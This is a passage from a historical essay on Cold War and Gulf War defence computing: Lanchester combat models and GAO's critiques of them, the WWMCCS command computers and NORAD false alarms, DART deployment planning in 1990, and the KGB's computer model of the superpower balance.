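Suppose A has 1,000 units and B has 800.

| Effectiveness of each B unit | Strength of A | Strength of B | Winner | Winner's survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000,000 | 960,000 | A | 200 |
| 1.5625 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | neither | 0 |
| 1.6 | 1,000,000 | 1,024,000 | B | about 122 |

Changing one coefficient by less than 7 per cent reverses the result. Suppose B's units are an expensive new American tank, A's are Soviet tanks, and trials put *E* anywhere from 1.4 to 1.7, depending on range and visibility. An office that wants the new tank can choose 1.6 and show B winning, while an office that would rather buy more of a cheaper tank can choose 1.5 and show B losing. Neither office is lying, because both values are consistent with the trials.

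The choice of equation can also decide the winner. Lanchester had a second formula, the linear law, for fire into an area where the shooters cannot tell which targets they have already hit. Under this law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. With *E* at 1.5, B has a strength of 1.5 × 800 = 1,200 against A's 1,000, so B wins a battle that it lost under the square law.

The choice between the linear and square laws matters for a country deciding between a few good weapons and many ordinary ones. GAO gave the example of 20 NATO tanks against 60 from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. To break even, each NATO tank would have to be three times as effective as its opponent under the linear law and nine times as effective under the square law. Analysts disagreed about when to use each law. For missiles fired at attacking aircraft, the Army's model used the linear law and a model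 in the Secretary of Defense's office used an approximation of the square law, and GAO could not say which was right.

The historical evidence is also inconclusive. In 1954 the analyst Engel fitted the square law to the battle of Iwo Jima and found that it very closely matched the number of survivors each day. Many later studies of other battles contradicted this result, and Engel himself warned against treating it as proof.

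### Rival models and missing records

GAO's auditors read more than 900 reports and articles for their 1980 review and interviewed officials across the Pentagon. They found that the Secretary of Defense's office, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services) and the Army each used a different model of the same war in Europe. When two offices disagreed, an outsider could not easily tell whether they disagreed about the enemy, the weapon or the calculations. GAO ranked the ways analysis can support a decision and called the lowest "advocacy", in which offices argue from different models without knowing how the other offices' models work. It treated advocacy as the existing practice.

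The Army's model, CEM, contained a number called the k-factor that largely determined how many soldiers and vehicles each side lost. Analysts found it by working backwards through the loss equations from the result of an earlier war game or a more detailed simulation. GAO saw some merit in this, since it let users fit the model to results they trusted. But a small change in the k-factor could drastically change the policy conclusion, and the model's documentation gave neither the values in use nor the battles they came from.

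The Secretary's own office kept worse records. It had extensively rewritten its model, LULEJIAN, and the only account of the changes was in one analyst's personal notes. A single analyst used LULEJIAN to work out how many tanks the United States should hold in reserve for a war. Two other models had a mathematical error that made air support for ground troops cancel itself out, so no amount of it could affect the battle. The second appeared in 1971, and reviewers did not find the error until 1973. Anyone who used either model to compare attack aircraft with artillery would have concluded that the aircraft were useless.

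The Pentagon replied that senior officials read studies, and that the director of each study decided how far to trust its model. It also said its rules already required every study to list its assumptions. The first point has some merit. GAO accepted that no single model determined a decision, but thought that many studies together built a consensus over time. The tank study is good evidence against the second point, because it went to senior officials as an issue paper even though its model was undocumented.

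### Why weak models stayed in use

Better data would have exposed many of these faults, but few people were collecting it. By the early 1970s the Defense Department had about 450 active models, simulations and games. According to the Dupuy Institute, a group that studies past battles, the RAND survey that counted them concluded that basic research on combat was lacking. Stockfisch described how, in the absence of this research, one organisation would enter the untested output of another's model into its own as fact, which he said produced "pseudodata". He wanted the Pentagon to move people from building models to running field trials and studying past wars.

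Stockfisch's complaints are specific enough to check. This matters because the Air Force paid for his report and many of the scores he attacked belonged to the Army, so a reader might suspect service rivalry. GAO, which had no stake in the contest between the services, reached similar conclusions, though it also drew on his work. There is also evidence that his remedy was practical. When the Army compared one of its battle simulations with a field trial of anti-tank missiles, it found significant errors in how the simulated terrain determined which units could see each other.

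Little had improved ten years after GAO's review. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, drew on a workshop of people who built and used combat models at RAND and two other laboratories. They wrote that the Pentagon was excited about faster computers and linked war games but showed far too little interest in whether the models were sound. In 1989, for instance, officials asked how far NATO could cut its forces before it could no longer cover the front. Estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the presenters did not at first mention the disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts had models built for American troops on the defensive.

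Davis and Blumenthal put much of the blame on how military organisations chose their models. A new model had to give the same answers as the old one, only faster. It also had to support the organisation's interests, for example by showing that a particular weapon was highly valuable, and agree with the impressions of the most senior officer concerned. In one dispute over cuts, for example, some officers wanted the A-10, an aircraft built to attack tanks, to be the first aircraft to go, and others wanted it to be the last. The big simulations could not settle the dispute because most left out effects of air power that were hard to measure, such as disruption of the enemy's movements and supplies. Different models left out different effects, so an office's choice of model could favour one side.

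None of this proves that a service knowingly picked a false number to win money. GAO said it was not criticising specific decisions, and Davis and Blumenthal wrote that their story had no villains. They showed that the models made such manipulation easy and hard to detect. A model whose results favoured the service that owned it could also stay in use without any deliberate deception, since nobody inside the service had a reason to question it.

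Secrecy kept outsiders from questioning combat models. The Army classified its 1968 volume of firepower values for weapons and units as Secret, so only people with clearance could see the value assigned to a tank. Competition also discouraged scrutiny. One modeller told Davis and Blumenthal that every simulation had serious flaws, and that opening one's work to criticism while competing for money and senior officers' attention was "to commit suicide". The field had no peer review to make modellers expose their work to criticism.

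In September 1990, *U.S. News & World Report* published an official estimate that a war with Iraq would leave 20,000 to 30,000 American soldiers dead or wounded. The Dupuy Institute recounts that the press traced the figure to Pentagon computer models and that the administration would not comment. American battle casualties in the war came to well under 1,000. The estimate may have been based on a different plan of attack or a more determined enemy. Without knowing the assumptions, outsiders could not tell whether the model was bad or the war had gone differently from the one it simulated.

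Davis and Blumenthal wanted an Office of Military Science to sponsor research, publish comparisons of models and circulate data. They opposed letting it approve or ban models because they expected that to lead to "bureaucratic mischief". The proposal would have brought work to institutions like their own, but they were criticising their own trade, which makes their account of its faults more credible.

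### The case for written assumptions

Alain Enthoven, who ran systems analysis for McNamara, thought it was a mistake to treat computers and judgement as alternatives. He argued that every decision about weapons rests on judgement, and that the only question is whether the people making it have clearly stated issues and reliable information. If an analyst uses a coefficient of 1.6 to calculate that NATO needs 30 divisions, opponents can challenge the coefficient, but they can check little when a general gives the same number from experience.

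Enthoven's best example was the balance of forces in Europe. In the 1950s many Western officials believed that the Soviet Union had 160 to 175 divisions and assumed that each was about as strong as a NATO division. That implied odds of nearly 10 to 1, which made a conventional defence look hopeless, so the United States planned to use nuclear weapons early. The assumption of equal strength was badly wrong. It had shaped nuclear strategy for years with no computer involved, and analysts could correct it only after someone had stated it and compared the divisions.

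An explicit measure is also easier to replace. During the Second World War the British put anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the crews shot down only about 4 per cent of the aircraft that attacked them. The guns seemed a waste until analysts measured ship losses instead. Of the ships attacked, 25 per cent of those without guns sank, compared with 10 per cent of those with them. But those analysts had records of real attacks, and the people modelling a war in Germany had no comparable data.

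The defence is sound only if critics can find the assumptions. The undocumented k-factor was no easier to challenge than a general's intuition, and it looked more scientific. Even complete documentation might not help much with 212,250 entries. GAO therefore wanted the Pentagon to prescribe the models and data for important disputes between services, so that an office with a different view would have to show which assumption it had changed. It also proposed in *DOD Simulations* that the Pentagon consider attaching to each set of results a statement of how well the simulation had been tested. GAO lists that recommendation as closed and not implemented.

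An untested model can still be useful if the analyst is honest about its purpose, as *Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* argues. In the example of 1,000 units against 800, an analyst who reports that B wins is relying on a guess. The analyst should instead report that B wins only if each of its units is more than about 1.56 times as effective, and say how good the evidence is that the true figure is above or below that. Officers and officials could then argue about how effective the tank is.

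### Joint analysis and wargaming since 2002

In 2002 the Pentagon set up a process to give its leaders common analysis for decisions on strategy, budgets and force size. War on the Rocks later published what it called an obituary for the process. Before the obituary appeared, Congress had ordered an independent study of the Pentagon's joint analysis, and the job went to Paul Davis, co-author of the "base of sand" paper. His 2016 report, *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense*, recommended more use of simple models and of war games with human players.

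GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that senior Pentagon leaders were still not getting the information they needed to change the size and make-up of the armed forces. The Pentagon had struggled to agree on a common starting point for its analyses and had no way to compare options across the services. The services' studies largely supported the forces they already had. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations that it update its shared scenarios and data, order the services to examine real alternatives, and find a way to analyse the forces jointly.

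In Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*, Mara Karlin, a former Pentagon strategy official, gave a political explanation for the lack of joint analysis. A serious joint analysis has to address money, and then some services lose. The three offices in charge had instead stopped working together, and Karlin said that "right now, everybody wins". Her explanation fits GAO's finding about the services' studies, though the process was also slow and cumbersome, which gave people a legitimate reason to avoid it.

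The Pentagon has also returned to war games with human players. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2015 that the department's ability to run them had "atrophied". GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) still found some of the old problems. Offices stored their games in systems that did not share data, and none of the five services it examined had set standard training or qualifications for the people who design and run them. The department also relied on contractors and research centres for many games and had not assessed the risks. The Pentagon accepted GAO's criticisms.

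A war game played once gives a single outcome that different players might not repeat, and using human players does not remove the temptation to use the result as a sales pitch. Becca Wasser, who ran the gaming lab at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the journalist Chris Gordon that the Pentagon should be cautious about relying on war games alone to argue for a weapon or a way of fighting. She said it should always pair their results with other research (Gordon, 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*).

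## Command computers and deployment planning from WWMCCS to the 1990 Gulf deployment

The World Wide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS (pronounced "wimex"), comprised the sensors, command posts, computers and communication lines through which the US President and Secretary of Defense directed American forces. Its computers did more practical work than the combat models the services used in budget disputes. They kept records of real units, processed warnings of missile attack and helped staffs plan how to move an army overseas. The Pentagon spent decades trying to make the computers work as one system, but nobody had enough authority over the commands and services that ran them.

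In the 1960s WWMCCS had 158 computer systems at 81 sites, running 30 general-purpose software systems. GAO's *Problems Associated With the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (1979) calls this a "loosely knit federation". Commands had developed their systems separately, without fully considering what other commands would need from them. For example, if a planner in Hawaii wanted a list of the transport aircraft available in Illinois, but the two headquarters stored dates and unit names in different formats, somebody would have had to print the list and retype it.

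The sociologist Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, traces this disorder to how the Pentagon overcame the armed services' resistance to central control. It let them shape much of the system, and they defined its requirements to suit themselves. Technology was only part of the problem. When North Korea shot down an EC-121, an American reconnaissance aircraft, in April 1969, three early reports took 38 minutes, 76 minutes and just over three hours to reach the Pentagon after entering the military communications network. Pearson thinks the delays arose because officials at each relay point hesitated to pass on news of a shootdown that nobody had confirmed.

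### One computer for every command

In January 1966 McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to study a single large purchase of standard computers. This made sense because the Pentagon could get a discount, train operators once and share spare parts, and if an attack destroyed one site, its surviving staff could work at another. The Air Force wanted the other services to adopt computer systems it was already developing, but the Joint Chiefs won control of the specification. In October 1971 the Pentagon chose Honeywell's 6000 series. It bought 35 systems over two years for $55.9 million, $35.7 million less than it had expected to pay.

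The Honeywell machines were suited to batch processing, in which a computer works through a queue of jobs and users collect the results later. That works for a monthly payroll, but an officer in a crisis needs to ask a question, read the answer and immediately ask another, which requires an interactive system. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (1980) explains why the standard machines handled interactive work badly. They loaded a whole program into memory at once, typically 25,000 to 40,000 characters, while other computers on sale since the 1960s loaded only the "page" in use, of 3,000 or 4,000 characters. With 240,000 characters of free memory, a machine could hold six of the largest programs or sixty of the larger pages, so paging let many more people work at once.

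The Pentagon could have known this before it bought the machines. In August 1970 the head of the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which watched for missile attacks, wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff about the need for an interactive system. GAO pointed out a related fault in the planned software that December.

The commands also used different programs, even though they had all been given the same model of computer. By 1980 they had about 470 applications of their own and 17 standard ones. Where records existed, GAO's auditors measured the share of each command's computer use that went to each kind.

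| Command | Standard software | Local software |
|---|---|---|
| Military Airlift Command | 2% | 98% |
| Strategic Air Command (batch jobs) | 2% | 98% |
| US Forces, Korea | 23% | 77% |
| Pacific Command | 41% | 59% |
| Army Forces Command | 44% | 56% |

Commands ran the standard programs largely because they had been ordered to use them for reporting to the Joint Chiefs. For their own work, they often found the standard information too old, too general or in the wrong format. The Pentagon replied that this was natural because commands had different missions. An airlift headquarters that had collected detailed reports from its own squadrons had no reason to wait for the Joint Chiefs to process a summary and send it back. This is reasonable, but it does not explain why so many local programs did similar jobs. Pentagon auditors had found such duplication in 1978, and GAO found no sign that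 anyone had checked how many of the 470 overlapped.

At least one workaround was clearly justified. Staff at Army Forces Command could search the same records with the standard data system or with a simpler local one called SCN5. In one comparison, SCN5 took a few seconds and the standard system up to 20 minutes. The standard system also required programming skills that only a few people at the headquarters had. Staff used SCN5 five to ten times as often as the standard system. Anyone could check their complaint by timing the two systems, which makes it more credible than a general claim that a command's needs are unique.

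The way WWMCCS was funded also discouraged the commands from sharing data. Each service paid for its own software, so a service that spent extra to make its data usable by the others would have benefited them at its own expense.

### The 1977 exercise

The Pentagon also tried to connect the standard computers through an experimental network that let staff at different headquarters hold typed conferences and exchange files. In March 1976 an internal memorandum put the time between failures at about 35 minutes. A year later six sites used the network in a military exercise called Prime Target 77. Pearson gives the number of "abnormal terminations", in which a hardware or software failure cut the user off, at the four sites with records. The Pentagon later supplied the number of successful log-ons.

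| Command | Attempts to log on | Successful log-ons | Abnormal terminations | Terminations as share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 295 | 286 | 132 | 45% |
| European | 124 | 118 | 54 | 44% |
| Readiness | 290 | 241 | 247 | 85% |
| Tactical Air | 63 | 62 | 44 | 70% |
| All four | 772 | 707 | 477 | 62% |

These figures confirm GAO's 62 per cent failure rate, but not Pearson's conclusion that the network "worked only about 38 percent of the time". As the Pentagon pointed out, a user might work for hours and complete hundreds of transactions before being cut off, and that session would still count as a failure. Readiness Command also had more terminations than successful log-ons, so some terminations must have come from failed attempts or from sessions that broke more than once. The safest reading is that users at these four sites often lost their connection, and that nobody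 knows how much working time they lost.

The Pentagon also objected that this was the worst of three exercises. Its newer figures showed that the network had been available 95.5 per cent of the time in November 1978, when the United States was responding to the mass deaths at Jonestown in Guyana. GAO replied that availability is not the same as reliability, because a user needs every part of the chain to work at once. If a site has seven components in a row and each works 99 per cent of the time, all seven work together 93 per cent of the time (0.99⁷). For six such sites, with 42 components, the figure is 66 per cent. GAO offered this as an illustration, not a measurement. During the Guyana crisis, however, a power failure did cut the Joint Chiefs' crisis team off from a conference. The computer still listed the team as signed on and would not let it sign on again, so the team was out of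 contact for more than an hour.

The network was useful when it worked. During an exercise run by the Joint Chiefs, Military Airlift Command used it to draw up preliminary tables of aircraft movements, which no staff had managed in such an exercise before. In July 1977 the Joint Chiefs approved the network for operational use, and officials argued that they could fix its faults only by letting it "evolve" with its users. Pearson is suspicious of this argument because it also suited the services, which could keep developing their own systems in the meantime.

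John Bradley, an engineer at the agency building the network, had concluded that it did not work. When his superiors would not act, he took his evidence to an official at the National Security Council in April 1977. The agency dismissed him two months later for "inefficiency, resistance to competent authority" and making false statements. Exercise results and later studies by his own agency supported his complaint about reliability, although users' enthusiasm suggests that he underrated what the network could do.

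### The auditors, the Pentagon and Honeywell

GAO published its main audit of the computers, *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, in December 1979. GAO found that the Pentagon had spent about $1 billion on them with little, if any, improvement, and was asking for more than $140 million a year to continue. No single person or office had a complete view of the programme, and the Pentagon had never defined what information commanders needed. GAO suggested that Congress consider withholding money for the network, upgrades to the standard machines, and a further study of whether computers were useful for command.

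The Pentagon and Honeywell wrote replies in the autumn of 1979, too late for the audit, and GAO printed them with its answers in June 1980. Gerald Dinneen, an assistant secretary of defense, called the audit's main conclusions incorrect. He wrote that "a capable system does exist" and that GAO wanted all activity to stop until a new one was ready, which GAO had not asked for. But Dinneen was right that nuclear planning, airlift and deployment planning already depended on the machines, so commands would suffer from their faults for longer if Congress cut money for repairs.

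The best evidence against his reply came from the Pentagon. In the summer and autumn of 1979 it had interviewed 272 people who used or managed the computers, and they considered the system neither adequate in a crisis nor reliable enough. But the survey also undercut GAO's emphasis on Honeywell's hardware. The Pentagon concluded from it that late, inaccurate and incomplete reports from the forces were a far greater obstacle than the machines. An Air Force audit in 1978 supports this view, because it found errors that an interactive computer would not have corrected. Of the units it checked, 47 per cent had misreported their readiness for combat, and some reports overstated the number of available people by as much as 24 per cent.

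Honeywell agreed with most of the audit. It said that the military's version of its operating software was more than five years behind the current one, and offered to modify the existing machines. Honeywell would have profited from this, and GAO objected that it would shut out other suppliers. By 1988, however, the Pentagon had spent or planned to spend about $155 million on upgrades, and GAO's *Command and Control* (1988) concluded that they would correct six of the seven faults the Pentagon had cited as reasons to replace the computers. It recommended deferring a $500 million purchase of new ones, partly because the Pentagon had still not defined what it needed them to do. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation.

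Acting on some of GAO's advice, House committees withheld several million dollars from the 1980 budget and demanded a plan for modernising the system. GAO's *The World Wide Military Command and Control Information System* (1981) found the plan slow and vague. In 1979 GAO had wanted one organisation to manage every WWMCCS computer, but now it called central management "necessary but unattainable" and recommended letting each command choose its own machines, as long as all of them used the same data formats and network rules. This was a better remedy than the purchase of 1971, because computers need to store a list in the same way to exchange it, but they don't need to be the same model.

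### Did the purchasing rules cause false alarms?

NORAD suffered most from the standard-computer policy. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs ordered it to use the standard machines, although it protested that they could not do the work. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD had to put off 49 requirements for missile warning and tracked most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit with less accurate calculations than it had planned. Making the standard software respond in real time cost nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of the resources for developing the new system's software. The system's start date slipped from 1976 to 1981. GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981) blames this on poor management and on attempts to "force-fit user requirements to a particular type of equipment".

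On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Test software had fed data from a simulated attack into the live display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, later wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure.

The false alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Early on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, more. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no display of the messages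 they were sending. Three days later they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it produced another false alarm. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from the defense secretary to President Carter, traced these two alarms and a six-second one on 28 May to the same component.

People prevented the errors from going further. On 3 June, staff at the command posts decided within minutes that the warning was false, because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. They had plenty of practice, having held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings in the previous 18 months, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). But the senators also noticed confusion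 after the warning had been dismissed, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that began while they were still looking for the source of a false one.

Hart and Goldwater also criticised the federal rules for buying computers, which made NORAD follow much the same procedures as an office buying a payroll machine. They wanted an exemption for missile warning, though they did not say that the rules had caused the false alarms. Representative Jack Brooks, after whom the main purchasing law was named, asked GAO to investigate. GAO found no law, regulation or directive that had caused the alarms. It attributed them to mistakes in procedure and a lack of software checks on outgoing messages.

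GAO also found that NORAD's delays arose after the purchase. Choosing and ordering the computers took 34 months, which was normal, but getting them working took another 121 months instead of the usual 30. This does not fully clear the law of blame for the delay, because the order to use standard machines had replaced the ordinary buying process, and NORAD's case could not show how well that process would have worked.

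The order to use standard computers may have contributed indirectly to the November alarm. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012). NORAD might have afforded one if it had not been paying to adapt unsuitable software, but GAO did not draw that connection, and NORAD could have spent the money on something else. After the alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre for $16 million, and officials gave the approvals in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The chip would probably have failed under any purchasing policy. NORAD later adopted a blank test message in a different format, which would have made the failure harmless had it been in use.

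### Moving an army to Saudi Arabia

Much of the same computer system supported planning for overseas deployments. Such a plan depends on a long list called time-phased force and deployment data. Each line covers a unit or a load of supplies and gives the number of people, the weight of the cargo, the home base, the ports or airfields at each end, the kind of transport, the day the load will be ready and the latest day it may arrive. Staffs count the days from the start of the deployment, so a line might put a tank battalion on a ship from Georgia with an arrival deadline of day 25.

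The lines affect one another because they share ships, aircraft and ports. If a commander moves a hospital forward by a week, something else has to wait. The older planning software handled such changes badly. RAND had described it as an automated version of a manual procedure, and the Pentagon accepted that it had not been designed for use in a crisis. It also stored data in a different format from the readiness reports, so planners could not easily check whether a listed unit was ready to deploy. In Nifty Nugget, a large exercise in 1978, participants from Army Forces Command found that the system's data was on average 8 to 12 hours old.

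The Pentagon's answer was the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), which would combine the separate programs for planning, deployment and parts of readiness reporting. In 1988 the Pentagon expected the upgraded Honeywell computers to begin supporting the first stage of JOPES in the last three months of 1990. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, and the United States began sending forces to Saudi Arabia on the 7th in Operation Desert Shield.

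Central Command, which ran the operation, had only a draft plan for defending Saudi Arabia and no finished deployment list, so planners had to build the list while units were already leaving. Few of them knew JOPES well, and it was hard to learn under pressure. Units turned up with more cargo than the list showed. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander, also moved combat units ahead of the units that would supply them, in case Iraq attacked early. That was a reasonable military choice, but it meant reordering many entries on the list at once. Staffs often arranged movements by telephone and corrected the database later, so other users could not rely on it.

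JOPES was only partly to blame for this. Better software would have made the changes quicker to enter, but Schwarzkopf would still have had no finished plan and would not have known how soon Iraq might attack.

### How DART tested a deployment

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, let planners edit a deployment list and quickly test whether the available transport could carry it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for much of the Pentagon's long-range research, developed it with the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. Two companies, BBN and ISX, did most of the building. Stephen Cross, who managed the work at DARPA, and Edward Walker of BBN described the project in a 1994 book chapter. The programmers worked with planners at US Transportation Command, giving them early versions and changing the software as the planners used it, much as programmers did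 decades later in the XVIII Airborne Corps. The programmers had a usable prototype within weeks. DART came too late for the first wave of Desert Shield, but planners used it for the second, when the Pentagon moved VII Corps from Germany to Saudi Arabia.

A planner began by loading the deployment list onto a workstation, which displayed it as tables and charts. The planner could then change many lines at once, for example by giving every unit in a brigade a new port. Next, a simulation assigned the loads to aircraft and ships day by day, within the limits of the transport and the ports. The planner checked which units would arrive late, changed the list and ran the simulation again.

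In an invented example of such a test, three units are ready to fly, and the aircraft can deliver 600 tons a day from day 1.

| Unit | Cargo (tons) | Needed by | Total due by then (tons) | Airlift capacity by then (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalion | 900 | Day 2 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Air defence battery | 1,500 | Day 4 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Field hospital | 1,200 | Day 5 | 3,600 | 3,000 |

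The first two units arrive on time. The hospital has 600 tons more cargo than the aircraft can carry by day 5, so the last of it arrives on day 6. The planner could fly the hospital ahead of the air defence battery, but the battery would then finish arriving on day 6, two days late. The planner could also fly 600 tons of surgical equipment by day 5 and send the rest of the hospital by sea. A real list had thousands of lines and many more limits, so planners needed a computer to find the shortfalls.

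The simulation could show that the hospital would be late, but a person had to decide whether to risk having too few surgeons or too little protection against air attack. People also had to choose which forces to send, approve the final list and check the data. If the air defence battery really weighed 1,800 tons, the first two units would need 2,700 tons of airlift by day 4, and a plan that had passed the test would fail at the airfield.

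DART therefore automated part of the planning and left the decisions to the staff. It succeeded where the standard software of the 1970s had struggled, partly because it did one job that planners already wanted done. Its builders could also watch planners do that job rather than guess the needs of every command in advance. Better hardware helped too, as a 1990 workstation gave each planner an interactive screen of the kind NORAD's commander had asked for twenty years earlier.

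### Did DART pay for 30 years of AI research?

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports DARPA's statement that DART alone had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of investment in AI. According to the textbook, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours a plan that would have taken weeks by older methods.

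The claim about time is plausible, because planners could now run in one sitting a test that had meant long waits for a shared computer. The claim about money needs much more evidence, and the textbook gives no figure for the savings or the investment. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme alone spent about $1 billion in the decade from 1983, although part of that went on chips and other hardware. A saving on that scale is conceivable in a war that cost about $61 billion. To prove it, DARPA would have to show which flights or ships DART made unnecessary, and what planners would have done without it. They would still have moved VII Corps, perhaps later or with more wasted trips. DARPA also had a reason to estimate high, because it was defending its own research budget.

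Even if the savings were that large, it isn't clear how much was due to AI. DART used methods and programming tools from AI research, but its users gained a great deal from a good editor, a database and a transport simulation, none of which depends on AI.

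## The KGB's computer estimate of the risk of nuclear attack

Operation RYAN was a Soviet intelligence programme, begun in 1981, to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies. Its name comes from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power and identify when the gap might tempt Washington to strike. The model informed the political and military leaders who would decide on war, but it did not draft their plans. It was also harder to check than DART, the deployment software of 1990, because DART's users soon learned whether a unit had reached Saudi Arabia on time, while the KGB was estimating the risk of an attack that never happened.

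Most of what is publicly known about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. The US government released the review in 2015 but blacked out many of its sources.

### Why Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack

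Much of the Soviet nuclear force was vulnerable. Missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but no bombers stood ready for immediate take-off and only 15 to 18 per cent of the missile submarines were usually at sea. Probably no more than three leaders could authorise a launch, so an attack that killed them first might prevent any reply. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised the warning time for missiles fired from the United States to about 30 minutes. But late that year the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations cut Moscow's warning to about eight minutes. The missile's range of 1,800 kilometres was in fact too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources credited it with 2,500.

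*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, argues that memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 shaped how Soviet leaders saw the threat. American forces also tested Soviet defences. According to *The 1983 War Scare* (Jones, 2013), the US Navy took 83 ships through Soviet waters in 1981 and eluded the systems meant to track them.

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a closed conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for a surprise nuclear attack. He was less certain in private. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes an East German record of a conversation that July, in which Andropov said the Americans were preparing for war but were "not willing to start a war". He thought they wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way. His view of the danger mattered most because he became the Soviet leader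 in November 1982.

### What the score measured

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer model. Soviet officials called this balance the "correlation of forces", which included economic and political strength as well as weapons. About 200 KGB employees entered data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program reportedly combined 40,000 elements, which its designers had weighted by importance.

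The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board gives these readings:

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | Safe, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | Reported score in 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and military leaders would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One sentence in the review mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors blacked out the words that would identify the source. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and it thought the model had no link to military operational plans.

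Because the score was relative, it could fall while the Soviet Union was growing stronger. In an invented example, American power is 1,000 units and Soviet power is 600, so the score is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60 per cent. Over five years American power rises to 1,200 and Soviet power to 612, so the score falls to 612 ÷ 1,200 = 51 per cent. A leader who saw only the scores might conclude that the Soviet Union was in decline, although its power had grown by 2 per cent.

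The model also did not measure the chance of an attack. KGB analysts treated a low score as a sign of danger because they assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Data on budgets and currency reserves could not test this assumption, and the United States had not attacked in the 1950s, when its nuclear lead was much larger. The choice of data was also questionable. The designers reportedly used the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, but a large workforce would matter far less in a nuclear war that lasted a day than in a war that lasted four years.

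The score had some basis, however. American analysts later ran simulations that approximated the model and found that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads needed for their wartime objectives. Soviet leaders were right to think their forces were vulnerable. But they could not use the model to determine whether anyone in Washington meant to exploit this, which was a question of strategic judgement. The board suspected that leaders trusted the score partly because it looked scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers.

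### How reporting fed the alarm

The other part of Operation RYAN relied on people. In November 1981 Moscow began sending KGB offices abroad lists of warning signs. In February 1983 it sent a standing order to its offices in NATO countries. Officers had to check how much blood the blood banks held, find out where leaders would shelter, and watch the heads of churches and banks. Moscow later asked its London office to observe slaughterhouses and post offices, and officers in the United States had to monitor the movement of expensive jewellery and rare paintings.

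The 1983 order required a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. This could have reassured Moscow, because an office that saw no signs of an attack would have to say so. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, did recall the operation as a stream of regular reports that one country or another was not about to drop nuclear bombs.

According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, none of the officers there who reported on politics believed that an attack was near, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They forwarded possible signs anyway. The office reported a local appeal for blood donors because blood drives were on the list of signs, and Moscow praised the report as especially interesting. In March 1984 the office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it as "of strategic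 importance". It sent a second urgent message that month because a junior officer had heard a BBC report on cruise missiles. The office usually left out its sources and the context, so Moscow could not easily tell that the reports repeated news that was already public.

Gordievsky called the result "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Moscow asked for alarming signs, officers supplied them, and the reports seemed to confirm Moscow's fears, so it asked for more.

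An invented example shows how this can raise a score when nothing has changed. Moscow gives an office a list of ten signs, each with a 20 per cent chance of appearing in any ordinary fortnight. The office reports only the signs it finds, an average of two per fortnight, and Moscow adds one point for each. After two reports, Moscow is worried and lengthens the list to 30 signs.

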